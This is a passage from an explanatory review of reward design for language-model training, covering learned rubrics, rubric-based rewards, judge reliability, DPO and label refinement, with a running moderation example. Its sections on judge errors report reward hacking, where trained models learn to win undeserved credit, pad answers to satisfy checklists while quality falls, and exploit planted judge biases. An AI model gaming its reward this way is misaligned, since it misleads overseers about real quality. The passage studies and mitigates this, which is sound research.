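One of the paper's examples shows why a separate rubric for each question can help. A user describes the suffering caused by wars and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One answer discusses armed conflict and the other discusses thumb wars. A judge from another project chose the first. Rubric-ARM's judge chose the second because its rubric included a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars.

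On a set of reward-model benchmarks, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8, compared with 70.1 for an earlier system that trained the writer and judge separately on examples, and 58.9 for Qwen3-8B with prompts alone. Training the writer before the judge in each round lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer misleading rewards. Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, which raised its average on tests of instruction following and general requests from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 using another reward model.

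Rubric-ARM is harder to inspect than a fixed list of criteria, since experts can't approve a new rubric for every question. It also requires training two models and needs far more data than the other methods. A fixed list is the better starting point for a team with a few hundred labels and one policy to enforce.

### Rules for the harassment labels

Suppose the moderation team from the earlier example searches for rules on the 800 posts that its two reviewers agreed on, 150 of them harassment, and a model proposes this one:

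*A post is harassment if it insults or threatens an identifiable person.*

A judge using the rule flags 160 posts, or 20% of the total, and 135 of them are harassment, a precision of 84%. The team reads the 25 wrongly flagged posts and finds that 18 quote abuse in order to report it. After the team adds an exception for such posts, 135 of the remaining 142 flags are correct, which raises precision to 95%.

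The rule still misses 15 posts. Nine of them insult nobody but urge others to target someone, with lines like "go and tell her what you think of her". A second rule against this catches all nine but wrongly flags three harmless posts. If the team treats every unflagged post as harmless, adding the second rule raises accuracy from 97.25% to 98%.

The second rule adds only 0.75 points and applies to 12 of the 800 posts. Findeis and colleagues' 10% cut-off would have deleted the rule, even though these posts may be the start of a pile-on. A team looking for rare but serious harm should lower the cut-off and count missed cases separately from overall accuracy.

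The 200 disputed posts can show which questions the policy needs to answer. Suppose that 70 of the 100 posts that only reviewer A called harassment insult politicians over their work, and 60 of the 100 that only reviewer B called harassment are rude jokes between people who seem to be friends. Each reviewer is applying a consistent rule. A criterion learned from A's labels would count the insults to politicians as harassment, and one learned from B's labels wouldn't. The labels can't show which rule is right, so the person responsible for the policy has to decide. Rulings on insults to politicians and on jokes between friends would settle 130 of the 200 disputes.

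The team should ask for those rulings on real posts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that people tend to agree with abstract principles whether or not they have thought about them. Two wordings of the same principle may also get different levels of support. A policy lead might approve both "protect people from insults" and "allow criticism of politicians" without noticing that they conflict on a particular post.

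Reviewers' written reasons can reveal such conflicts sooner. The team learns more from a note such as "politicians should expect this" than from the label alone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that builds principles from people's reasons as well as their choices, so that the principles stay closer to what the annotators were thinking. The paper still advises having people review the final list, because the method can produce inappropriate principles.

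### How much the rules add

The headline comparison of 70 pairs with 26 million makes the rules look more powerful than they are. Qwen3-8B had already learned a great deal about good answers. Unlike the reward model, it also used criteria written by a model four times its size, and its score came from a majority vote of ten judgements on each item.

Xie and colleagues gave the same number of votes to judges with other prompts, which makes for a fairer comparison. These are the scores on RewardBench 2:

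| Criteria in the judge's prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| A prompt that people wrote for another benchmark | 78.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% | 82.6% | 86.2% |
| Learned list from HelpSteer3 | 80.9% | 82.3% | 86.9% |

With the handwritten prompt, Qwen3-8B also scored above the trained reward model's 78.2%, and Qwen3-32B scored higher than it did with the learned list. However, the learned list had the best average over four benchmarks for all three judges, although its lead over Inverse Constitutional AI with Qwen3-8B was only 0.15 points.

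Choosing the criteria well explains only part of the gain. When Xie and colleagues picked criteria from the pool at random, Qwen3-32B scored 79.1%, which is 3.6 points above its score with no criteria and about half of the full method's improvement. Having some sensible criteria in the prompt seems to matter about as much as choosing them well. The choice of judge model matters more than either, as Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 43.8% to 45.4% with the learned list.

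*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the method to images, reaches a similar conclusion. Its rubrics improved three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points, and it argues that such models already encode people's preferences but need an explicit way to apply them. If so, learned rules will help least where the judge doesn't have the relevant information, such as the meaning of a new coded slur, unless someone writes it into the rules.

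### Rules that explain mistakes

A language model can find a reason for almost any choice. Xie and colleagues eventually found criteria that reproduced 95.8% of the human labels in HelpSteer3. Some of those labels are probably mistakes or minority views, since raters often disagreed in the earlier HelpSteer2. The method very likely found criteria to justify many of these mistakes and minority views too.

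Judges are also easily swayed by labels they can see. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave language model judges misleading labels and found that, with ordinary prompts, they mostly agreed with the labels. A model that sees the human choice before it writes a rule may be just as likely to justify a wrong choice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* calls the check against the original label a "weak safeguard", which seems right, because the check removes criteria that fail to explain the label but doesn't test whether the label was correct.

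Selecting by coding rate could make this worse, because the formula uses only the meaning of the criteria, not how many labels each one explains. A strange criterion written to justify one mislabelled pair is unlike the others, so the algorithm may select it over a sensible criterion that resembles one already on the list. A team can reduce this risk by testing every criterion on other pairs and dropping the inaccurate ones before selecting for variety.

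The test needs plenty of pairs. A worthless rule that applies to 20 pairs will match at least 14 of them by luck about 6% of the time, so about 23 of 400 worthless candidates would appear to have a precision of 70% or more. If each rule applied to 200 pairs, a worthless one would almost never reach 70%.

A search for principles can fit its own data too closely. Clifford and colleagues chose principles that worked well together under a majority vote, and the vote matched 69.5% of the labels used in the search but only 60.7% of new ones. The final score should therefore come from labels that the team hasn't used to write, choose or revise any rule.

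Testing a learned rule on newly labelled examples can show that it fits random labelling errors, but not that it fits a mistake the labellers share. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in AlpacaEval, the principles learned from those labels also worked on unseen pairs, because the labels on those pairs were reversed too. If both reviewers treat a coded slur as harmless, a learned rule that allows it will pass every test on their labels. But people can read a written rule and notice the problem, and this is the main advantage of written rules over a reward model.

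### A list doesn't say how to combine its rules

A post may insult a politician and also quote someone else's abuse. If one rule requires removing it and another requires leaving it up, the result depends on which rule has priority. Clifford and colleagues tested how much priority matters by applying the same principles with a language model judge and with a simple majority vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% after the researchers improved the principles.

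Different models can also apply the same rule differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model gave the same answer about 80% of the time when it repeated the task. A team that changes its judge therefore has to test its rules again, even if their wording stays the same.

Much of the ambiguity goes away if the team writes the priorities down. For example, it might say that the exception for quoted abuse overrides the rule on insults, but that a direct threat overrides the exception. The team can look for missing priorities in pairs on which a judge and a simple vote disagree.

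### Agreement with the team's own experts

RewardBench 2 measures agreement with its own answers, which may have little to do with a particular company's standards. The best judge in the study by Clifford and colleagues averaged 65.5% on people's everyday preferences. The models and datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but a judge's 80% agreement on a benchmark is no reason to expect 80% on a team's own data.

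A judge can also apply the same criteria to a different standard than the experts do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges with trained raters on ELLIPSE, a set of essays. When one judge's grade differed from the raters' grade, it was lower 99.5% of the time. Random mistakes by the raters would have caused differences in both directions, so the judge was probably stricter than they were.

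How much this matters depends on how the team uses the grades. A judge that marks every answer to a question one point too low does no harm in GRPO, which compares answers only with each other. But if the team accepts only answers that score 4 or more, the same judge will reject many good ones. Adding expert-graded examples to the prompt or lowering the threshold may fix this.

The sample has to be large enough to show a useful difference. With 200 expert labels, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is twice the gap between the learned rules and the trained reward model on RewardBench 2. Testing both systems on the same items gives a more precise comparison, because the team can count the items that only one system gets right.

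### When the list is enough

If the task is to label posts, the team can put the finished rules in a language model's prompt and use its labels without training. This is probably enough when the model agrees with each expert about as often as the experts agree with each other, and when the team can afford a model call for every post. The policy is also easy to change. If the company decides that insults to politicians are acceptable, someone can edit one sentence and rerun the tests the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new labels and another training run.

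The team can also have the model check each rule separately and combine the results with a simple formula, which shows which rules led to a decision. With their improved principles, Clifford and colleagues found that a majority vote matched 64.6% of labels, almost as many as the 65.5% matched by the language model judge. Small decision trees, which check one rule at a time, matched only 62.3%. Trees can't easily combine many weak signals, but they may suit a policy with a few firm rules and exceptions.

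For writing tasks, the team should start by putting the rules in the prompt of the model that writes the answers. If the answers then satisfy the experts, the team doesn't need reinforcement fine-tuning. If the model can recognise a good answer but doesn't reliably write one, the rules may be more useful as a reward.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a trained reward model is still worth considering when the team has a large set of reliable comparisons and cares more about accuracy than readable rules. The strongest 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, well above Qwen3-8B with the learned list. It also takes less compute to run, since it needs one pass per answer while the judge used ten votes, and the difference adds up during training.

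## Using written criteria as the reward

A judge marks each written criterion as met or not met, and software combines the marks into one number, which serves as the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls these yes-or-no criteria "atomic". "Analytic" rubrics instead score each quality on a scale.

### From marks to a number

Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

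R = [Σ w × g (over positive weights) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w| (over all weights)

where g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. An answer therefore earns credit for each good quality it has and each fault it avoids.

Suppose the moderation team wants the model to explain its labels, and uses four criteria:

- Names the rule that the post breaks (weight 5)
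- Quotes the sentence that breaks it (weight 3)
- Uses plain language (weight 2)
- Cites a rule that doesn't exist (weight −4)

The absolute values of the weights add up to 14. An explanation that names the right rule in plain language, quotes nothing, and invents no rule scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 11/14, or 0.79. If it also cited an invented rule, it would lose the 4 points and score 7/14, or 0.50.

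*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a different convention, taken from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote criteria. This convention subtracts points for faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights only, so the same two explanations get 7/10 and 3/10. Scores under the two conventions differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which standard GRPO cancels. But if the code raises negative scores to 0, all answers with negative scores get the same reward, even when some are worse than others.

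Some faults are serious enough that an answer should get no credit, whatever its merits. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels the credit for positive criteria when a fault is confirmed. Under this scheme, the explanation with the invented rule would get no credit for naming the right one.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI used a similar method to control how a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that human comparisons had introduced unintended habits. For example, when ranking replies to messages about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere.

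The researchers wrote yes-or-no statements instead, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a reply. The total reward was

score from an ordinary reward model + Σ (weight × probability)

The researchers wrote rules for which combinations of statements were ideal, less good or unacceptable, and had a model write replies of each kind. They then fitted the weights so that the rewards ranked those replies in the right order. The only human labels were for 518 replies, which the researchers labelled themselves and used to improve the grader's prompts. The grader's accuracy on those labels rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest.

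The model trained with written criteria scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so much of the advantage came from avoiding the excessive caution that the human feedback had taught.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a separate rubric for each question, whereas OpenAI's rules covered one policy. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o and o3-mini turned each reference answer into a rubric averaging 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

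"Rubrics as Rewards" compared two ways of using the criteria. In the explicit version, the judge marks whether each criterion is met, and software adds up the weights of those that are. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list and gives one grade from 1 to 10. The main baseline was a judge that graded from 1 to 10 without any criteria. The implicit version improved scores over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

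The implicit version, which showed the judge specific criteria without adding up weights, also did better overall than the explicit one and gave the best result. Using the same four generic criteria for every question (correct, complete, concise and helpful) did worse than using specific ones.

To see where good criteria come from, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows below use the implicit version:

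| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| One overall grade | 23.9% |
| One overall grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Giving the model reference answers to write criteria from raised the score by 3.9 points. Criteria that a model extracted from answers experts had written or approved worked about as well as criteria written by physicians. The 1.1-point difference between the two is too small to matter, since a run that appears to use the same kind of criteria scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper.

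Written criteria can partly make up for a small judge, but the benefit is uneven. The gain was largest with the weakest judge, Qwen-7B, where criteria raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With Qwen-14B as the judge, the score only moved from 24.9% to 25.0%. The gains with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-32B fell in between.

The importance labels and pitfalls did not measurably improve the score. It was 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 37.2% without the pitfalls. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

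Confusing wording may also have contributed. According to the paper, meeting a pitfall criterion is supposed to be good, as in "the response avoids misinformation". But the instructions for writing medical rubrics called for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one printed example describes an answer that leaves out a risk. If a judge takes that criterion literally and the software adds its weight, an answer earns credit for leaving out the risk. A team can check for this by running a good and a bad answer through every criterion and confirming that the good one earns more reward.

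### A rubric from about 100 graded examples

Most teams have far fewer than 20,000 reference answers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) built one fixed rubric from about 100 examples at the investment company Vanguard. Their model rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 according to whether the documents it found answered the question, and explained their grades.

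Four criteria came out of the explanations, and a judge scores each from 0 to 2:

| Criterion | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the user's meaning | 0.35 | 2 | 0.350 |
| Keeps important names, dates and numbers | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Makes the query more specific | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 | 2 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.750 |

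Before training, they checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones in line with the experts' grades. The rewrites came from the same sample that had supplied the explanations, so this test was easier than one on new examples. The final reward combined the rubric score, weighted at 15%, 30% or 45%, with an automatic search score.

They tested this on Natural Questions, a public set of questions, instead of financial ones. Recall is the share of questions for which one of the top three results contained the answer:

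| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail on finding the answer | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

The headline gain of 6 points is relative to the pass-or-fail reward, which made search worse than using the original question. The gain over the original question is about 2 points. The rubric still seems to help, because its effect appeared at all three weights and two judges that weren't given the rubric also scored the resulting answers slightly higher. The graded search score gave GRPO nearly as many useful groups but didn't improve recall. Computing that score also requires a stored answer to every question, which a team with purely subjective work won't have.

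### When the judge misapplies a criterion

HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so a high score there could mean that a model has learned to satisfy rubrics instead of giving better answers. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, with a separate run for each combination of subject and judge. The reward came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was also used in *Rubrics as Rewards*, or a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same criteria, but its grades did not count toward the reward.

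| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the panel | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly accepted | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Criteria wrongly rejected | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| New credits that the panel rejected | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

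The two middle rows are shares of all verdicts, although they appear in the paper as false positive and false negative rates. A false positive rate is normally a share of the unmet criteria, and a false negative rate is a share of the met ones. The untrained model met about 29% of medical criteria, so the weak judge's false positive rate in medicine was roughly 10.3 / 71, or 15%, and its false negative rate was roughly 6.8 / 29, or 23%. That gives a J of about 0.6, so random errors of this size would only have slowed training.

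The last row shows that the errors weren't random. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share (by weight) of the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit were rejected by all three panel members. That share rose from 39% to 65%. The rise is better evidence than either number alone, because a judge's verdict can flip by chance, which makes some rejections unavoidable. With the weak judge, a growing share of what the model learned was how to get undeserved credit. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine.

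The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming the rule when the criterion also asked for a quotation.
- In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer hadn't stated.
- In 29%, the answer covered the right topic but didn't make the required point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

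Training with the weak judge still produced some real improvement. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 21.4%. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, and the 6.3-point gain that remained at step 450 with the weak judge partly supports that view. But the weak judge's reward was still rising when quality began to fall, so it could not be used to tell when to stop training.

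The panel is only a rough standard. On criteria that human experts had marked, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for the strong judge and 75 to 76 for the weak one. The panel's members were therefore about as close to the experts as the strong judge was, and some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved.

### Making verdicts more reliable

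The best-supported option is a stronger judge, but even the most capable models misread criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case where DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted output in English because the user had written in English, even though the rubric required Chinese. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct answer for not calling a measure "necessary", though the criterion didn't require that.

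Better wording can prevent some of these mistakes. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a procedure for each criterion:

1. The author grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees.
2. If it doesn't, the author looks for ambiguity and rewrites the criterion.
3. The author edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

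The criterion "avoid alliteration", written for a poem, failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. It worked once its author specified repeated stressed consonants. The paper also recommends splitting broad criteria and including the correct facts, so that the judge doesn't have to recall them. Splitting should help with the most common kind of undeserved credit, which judges give when a response meets only part of a criterion.

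A panel of judges can also do the grading. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. Its method uses a panel as the reward and accounts for how much the judges disagree. A panel costs more, though, and its judges may share a weakness.

A model will probably find some weaknesses anyway. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders, reports an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six of those runs.

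Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They put the criteria in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if the criteria were in its prompt. Across the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's grades and was smallest within 100 steps of when the grades peaked.

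The same test supports trying the criteria in a prompt before training. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 out of 1 when its prompt included the criteria and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge raised the 0.25 to 0.38 at best. The comparison overstates the benefit of prompting because the criteria often contained the facts a good answer needed, and nobody has such criteria for a new question. But a team with one fixed policy can include all its criteria in every prompt.

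### When the criteria leave out what matters

A perfect judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the untrained medical model with those from the model trained with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also graded specific qualities from 1 to 7:

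| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting helps explain this pattern. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly.

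The fall in quality may be smaller than the table suggests. When grading without a rubric, the panel was instructed to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong, a typical fault of the trained model. On HealthBench questions, the overall grade fell by only 0.24. In medicine, overall quality fell about half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and the fall was smaller still in science. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once and present the link to the rubrics' contents as a correlation.

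### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, so adding the missing criteria may not be enough to fix it. If every criterion adds points separately, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. In one example, a user wrote "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

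Training Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a standard weighted sum of criterion scores as the reward, raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which ask whether the answer gets the main decision right and states it clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Making the answers 42% shorter didn't help.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the moderation example, the team could group naming the rule, quoting the sentence and not inventing a rule, for a combined weight of 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, and keep plain language separate with a weight of 2. The explanation that quotes nothing would then fall from 11/14 to 2/14, because it would get credit only for plain language.

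ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "fails if the answer delays urgent care". With both changes, the model scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' separate criteria. The second score is 10.8 points higher than with the weighted sum, but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so how the criteria are combined explains only part of the problem.

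Grading edited answers can reveal this weakness before training, as the researchers showed with 300 medical cases. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little:

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

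Under the weighted sum, a model could delete its most important advice, mention one more medical term and come out ahead.

When criteria are grouped, an answer that meets four of the five in a group gets no more credit than one that meets none. If the model rarely meets every criterion in a group, most of its answers will get the same reward and it will learn little from GRPO. A sensible compromise is to group only the criteria that are useless without each other.

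Not every task needs this. In writing, judges without a rubric almost never preferred the untrained model, so the ordinary weighted sum seems to have worked. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model in 66% or 94% of comparisons, depending on the judge. In science, one judge preferred it in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, which is a good reason to have experts do the final comparison.

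Other researchers change the rubric itself, at different stages:

- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training, based on the model's mistakes.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model can't keep optimizing for the same list. This needs no new writing, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote.

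The moderation team's own reviewers are probably the best source of missing criteria. They can compare answers from before and after a short training run without seeing the rubric. If they prefer the older answers, their reasons show what the rubric lacks.

### What a rubric leaves to judgement

Splitting a judgement into criteria makes grading more consistent. Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate when they check for one specific thing, such as an apology, than when they apply a whole policy at once. A rubric can also work better as a reward than its benchmark accuracy would suggest. *Checking the Checkers* reports a checklist judge that scored worse than specialised reward models on a benchmark but produced better models when used as the reward in training.

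Scoring each criterion separately also shows why the reward changed. If explanations start to score higher, the team can see whether they name the right rule more often or just use plainer language, and can then have reviewers check the criterion whose score rose fastest. A single overall grade would show only that the score had gone up.

The team still has to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts. In the moderation example, an explanation that has all three good qualities but cites an invented rule gets 10/14. One that only names the right rule and invents nothing gets 9/14, so training favours the first. If the weight on inventing rules were −6 instead of −4, the scores would be 10/16 and 11/16, and training would favour the second.

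Neither weight is more correct than the other. The team can show its experts pairs like this and fit the weights to their choices, much as Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to a ranking. The weights will then reflect those experts' priorities.

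## Training and prompting methods that rely less on the reward

When neither cleaner labels nor a rubric gives a team a reward it can trust, the team can still use its judgements in ways that do less damage if some are wrong. It can train on pairs of answers, use the pairs to repair a set of example answers, or improve the model's prompt without changing its weights.

### Training directly on comparisons

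Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a question, an answer that somebody preferred and an answer they rejected. As *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) explains, RLHF first fits a reward model and then trains the language model against it, while DPO does both in a single step. For each pair, it tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

margin = ln(new / old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new / old probability of the rejected answer)

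The old probabilities come from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training increases the margin by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The margin can grow even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

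The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For the model to imply a 90% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, β × margin has to reach ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one must rise ninefold. With β = 0.1, they must rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, though if both answers are 200 tokens long, this takes a change of only 5% to 6% in the probability of each token. A small β lets the labels move the model much further than a large one does.

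If the team collects all its pairs before training, the model can't discover new answers that fool a grader, as it can in reinforcement fine-tuning. But DPO treats every label as correct. If a pair appears only once and its label is wrong, nothing in the loss stops the margin from growing, so a model trained for long enough will learn the mistake. DPO can also overoptimize, as methods with a separate reward model can.

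### When examples and comparisons are both unreliable

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested DPO with poor supervision on school mathematics (GSM8K), SQL database queries (BIRD) and following instructions safely (SaferPaca). These tasks have reference answers, so the researchers could measure how much the poor supervision reduced performance.

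In four experiments, a small language model supervised a larger one, with model sizes of 2 billion, 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The small model learned from correct example answers, then answered new questions. Its answers, which contained many mistakes, served as demonstrations for the larger model. A classifier built on the same small model compared pairs of answers. It was trained to pick correct examples over worse answers from partly trained versions of the small model.

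The larger model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations, then several rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). In each round, it wrote two answers to each question and the classifier chose one.

After SFT, the larger model beat its supervisor on every task, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. But it was still far less accurate than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, so it had learned many of the supervisor's errors.

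DPO should have corrected those errors, but it added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. To find out why, Ye and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a perfect judge that compared answers with the true solution. DPO then improved the model, even when the model had started from the unreliable demonstrations, so bad comparisons were a large part of the problem.

They also varied β with feedback entirely from the perfect judge, entirely from the unreliable classifier, or half from each. With perfect feedback, a weaker penalty always gave better results, because the model could move far enough to unlearn its errors. With unreliable feedback, a weak penalty let the model exploit the classifier's mistakes, and accuracy fell. Only a suitably strong penalty gave any improvement, but it also kept the model too close to its starting point to correct much.

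The result is a warning for teams that plan to use DPO because their reward is bad. It doesn't show whether GRPO would have done better or worse, since Ye and colleagues chose DPO because it is stable and needs little compute, and built their comparison around it.

### Repairing the examples

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Train a model on the current demonstrations with SFT.
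2. Have it write an alternative answer to each question.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between the stored answer and the alternative.
4. If the supervisor prefers the alternative, store it in place of the original.
5. Train a new model on the updated set and repeat.

A model might repeat a bad demonstration it has memorised, so Ye and colleagues use cross-labelling, in which a model trained on one half of the data writes the alternatives for the other half.

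Suppose 60% of the stored answers are right, the model is right 70% of the time, and the supervisor picks a right answer over a wrong one 75% of the time. If all these errors are independent, the share of right answers after one round is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.75 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 76.5%

The first term covers questions where both answers are right, and the second covers questions where only one is right. If the supervisor chose correctly only 60% of the time, the share would be 69.6%, slightly worse than if the model's answers replaced all the stored ones. A team can estimate these three numbers from a small checked sample before committing to the method.

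A bad choice does limited damage here, as a single wrong example usually does in SFT, and it may be replaced in the next round. Because each round trains a new model, no drift penalty keeps it close to the previous model and its errors.

Refinement improved on SFT and beat DPO in all four experiments, which covered mathematics, SQL and safe instruction-following. The paper plots most of these gains as curves, which show refinement improving steadily over several rounds while DPO stays roughly flat or declines. The SQL result deserves less weight because Zhu and Kang later found errors in 62% of the BIRD training items they sampled, so the "correct" SQL answers in this study were often wrong.

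Ye and colleagues then replaced the small models with recruited workers, who wrote demonstrations and compared answers under time pressure, using general requests from the Alpaca dataset. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model on the results. Refinement again improved on the first SFT model and outperformed DPO. This is the most relevant test for a team with hurried raters, although it covers only one type of task.

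The method has two limits. Refinement was unnecessary when the demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, as DPO worked well. If the people who choose between answers share the demonstrators' mistakes, they will keep the bad examples. The small models in these experiments probably shared some weaknesses, but both had learned from correct answers, so reviewers who all misunderstand a policy would be a harder case.

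The moderation team could use refinement for the explanations that accompany its labels. Reviewers write the first set in a hurry, and a model trained on that set writes alternatives. A senior reviewer then picks the better explanation in each pair, which takes much less time than writing one.

### Versions of DPO for noisy labels

Several variants of DPO try to account for wrong labels. The simplest, label smoothing, assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and trains on a mixture of the two possible labels:

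(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given + ε × loss with the label reversed

With ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for the labelled answer is 80%, so training stops widening the margin at that point.

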